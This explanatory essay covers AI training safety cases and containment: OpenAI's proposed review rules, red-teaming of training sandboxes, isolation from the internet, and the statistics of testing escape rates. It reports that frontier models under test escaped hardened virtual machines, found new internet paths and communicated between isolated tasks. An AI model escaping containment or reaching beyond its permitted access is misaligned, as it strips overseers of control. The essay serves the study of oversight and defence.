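On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields is difficult.

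The proposal's main recommendation for containment is *red-teaming*, or attacking one's own defences to find weaknesses. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should use models from the training runs to attack the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service a model could access, which would have included the package service. The guidelines do not cover models that employees or customers are already using.

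The proposal also has rules for reviewing the evidence. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone outside the training team must write a dissenting report, that each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, and that auditors must have enough access to check the claims. If a new security flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause all affected runs. The pause rule is sensible for any argument that depends on a trusted base.

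OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them. This would help with a problem Mickens raises, that the public cannot fully verify the companies' accounts of what happened. If OpenAI published a commitment to its transcripts every day, a later investigator could confirm that the company had handed over the originals, but not that they were complete.

Since then, OpenAI has moved closer to total isolation. It now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models only without live internet access, and says it has cut the whole training cluster off from the internet. Its evidence that this works still comes from tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists the weaknesses its strongest models found when they attacked the new defences: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways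 to communicate between isolated tasks. Such tests are worth running because they find weaknesses like these, but the findings also suggest that others may remain.

Testing alone takes many runs to show that escapes are rare. To be 95% confident that the escape rate is no higher than the one in 23,500 that Anthropic found, a tester would need about 70,000 independent runs without an escape. Even then, the result might not hold for a more capable model.

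No laboratory appears to have promised cryptographic or formal evidence of containment. Anthropic's closest published work is FlashProve, which does not address containment. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused a year earlier. An agent with access that broad could do serious harm without leaving its permitted environment, so even a perfect proof of containment would give limited reassurance.

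OpenAI's leaders more recently suggested that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce them. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. An inference proof could in principle confirm such a score for a committed model without revealing its weights.
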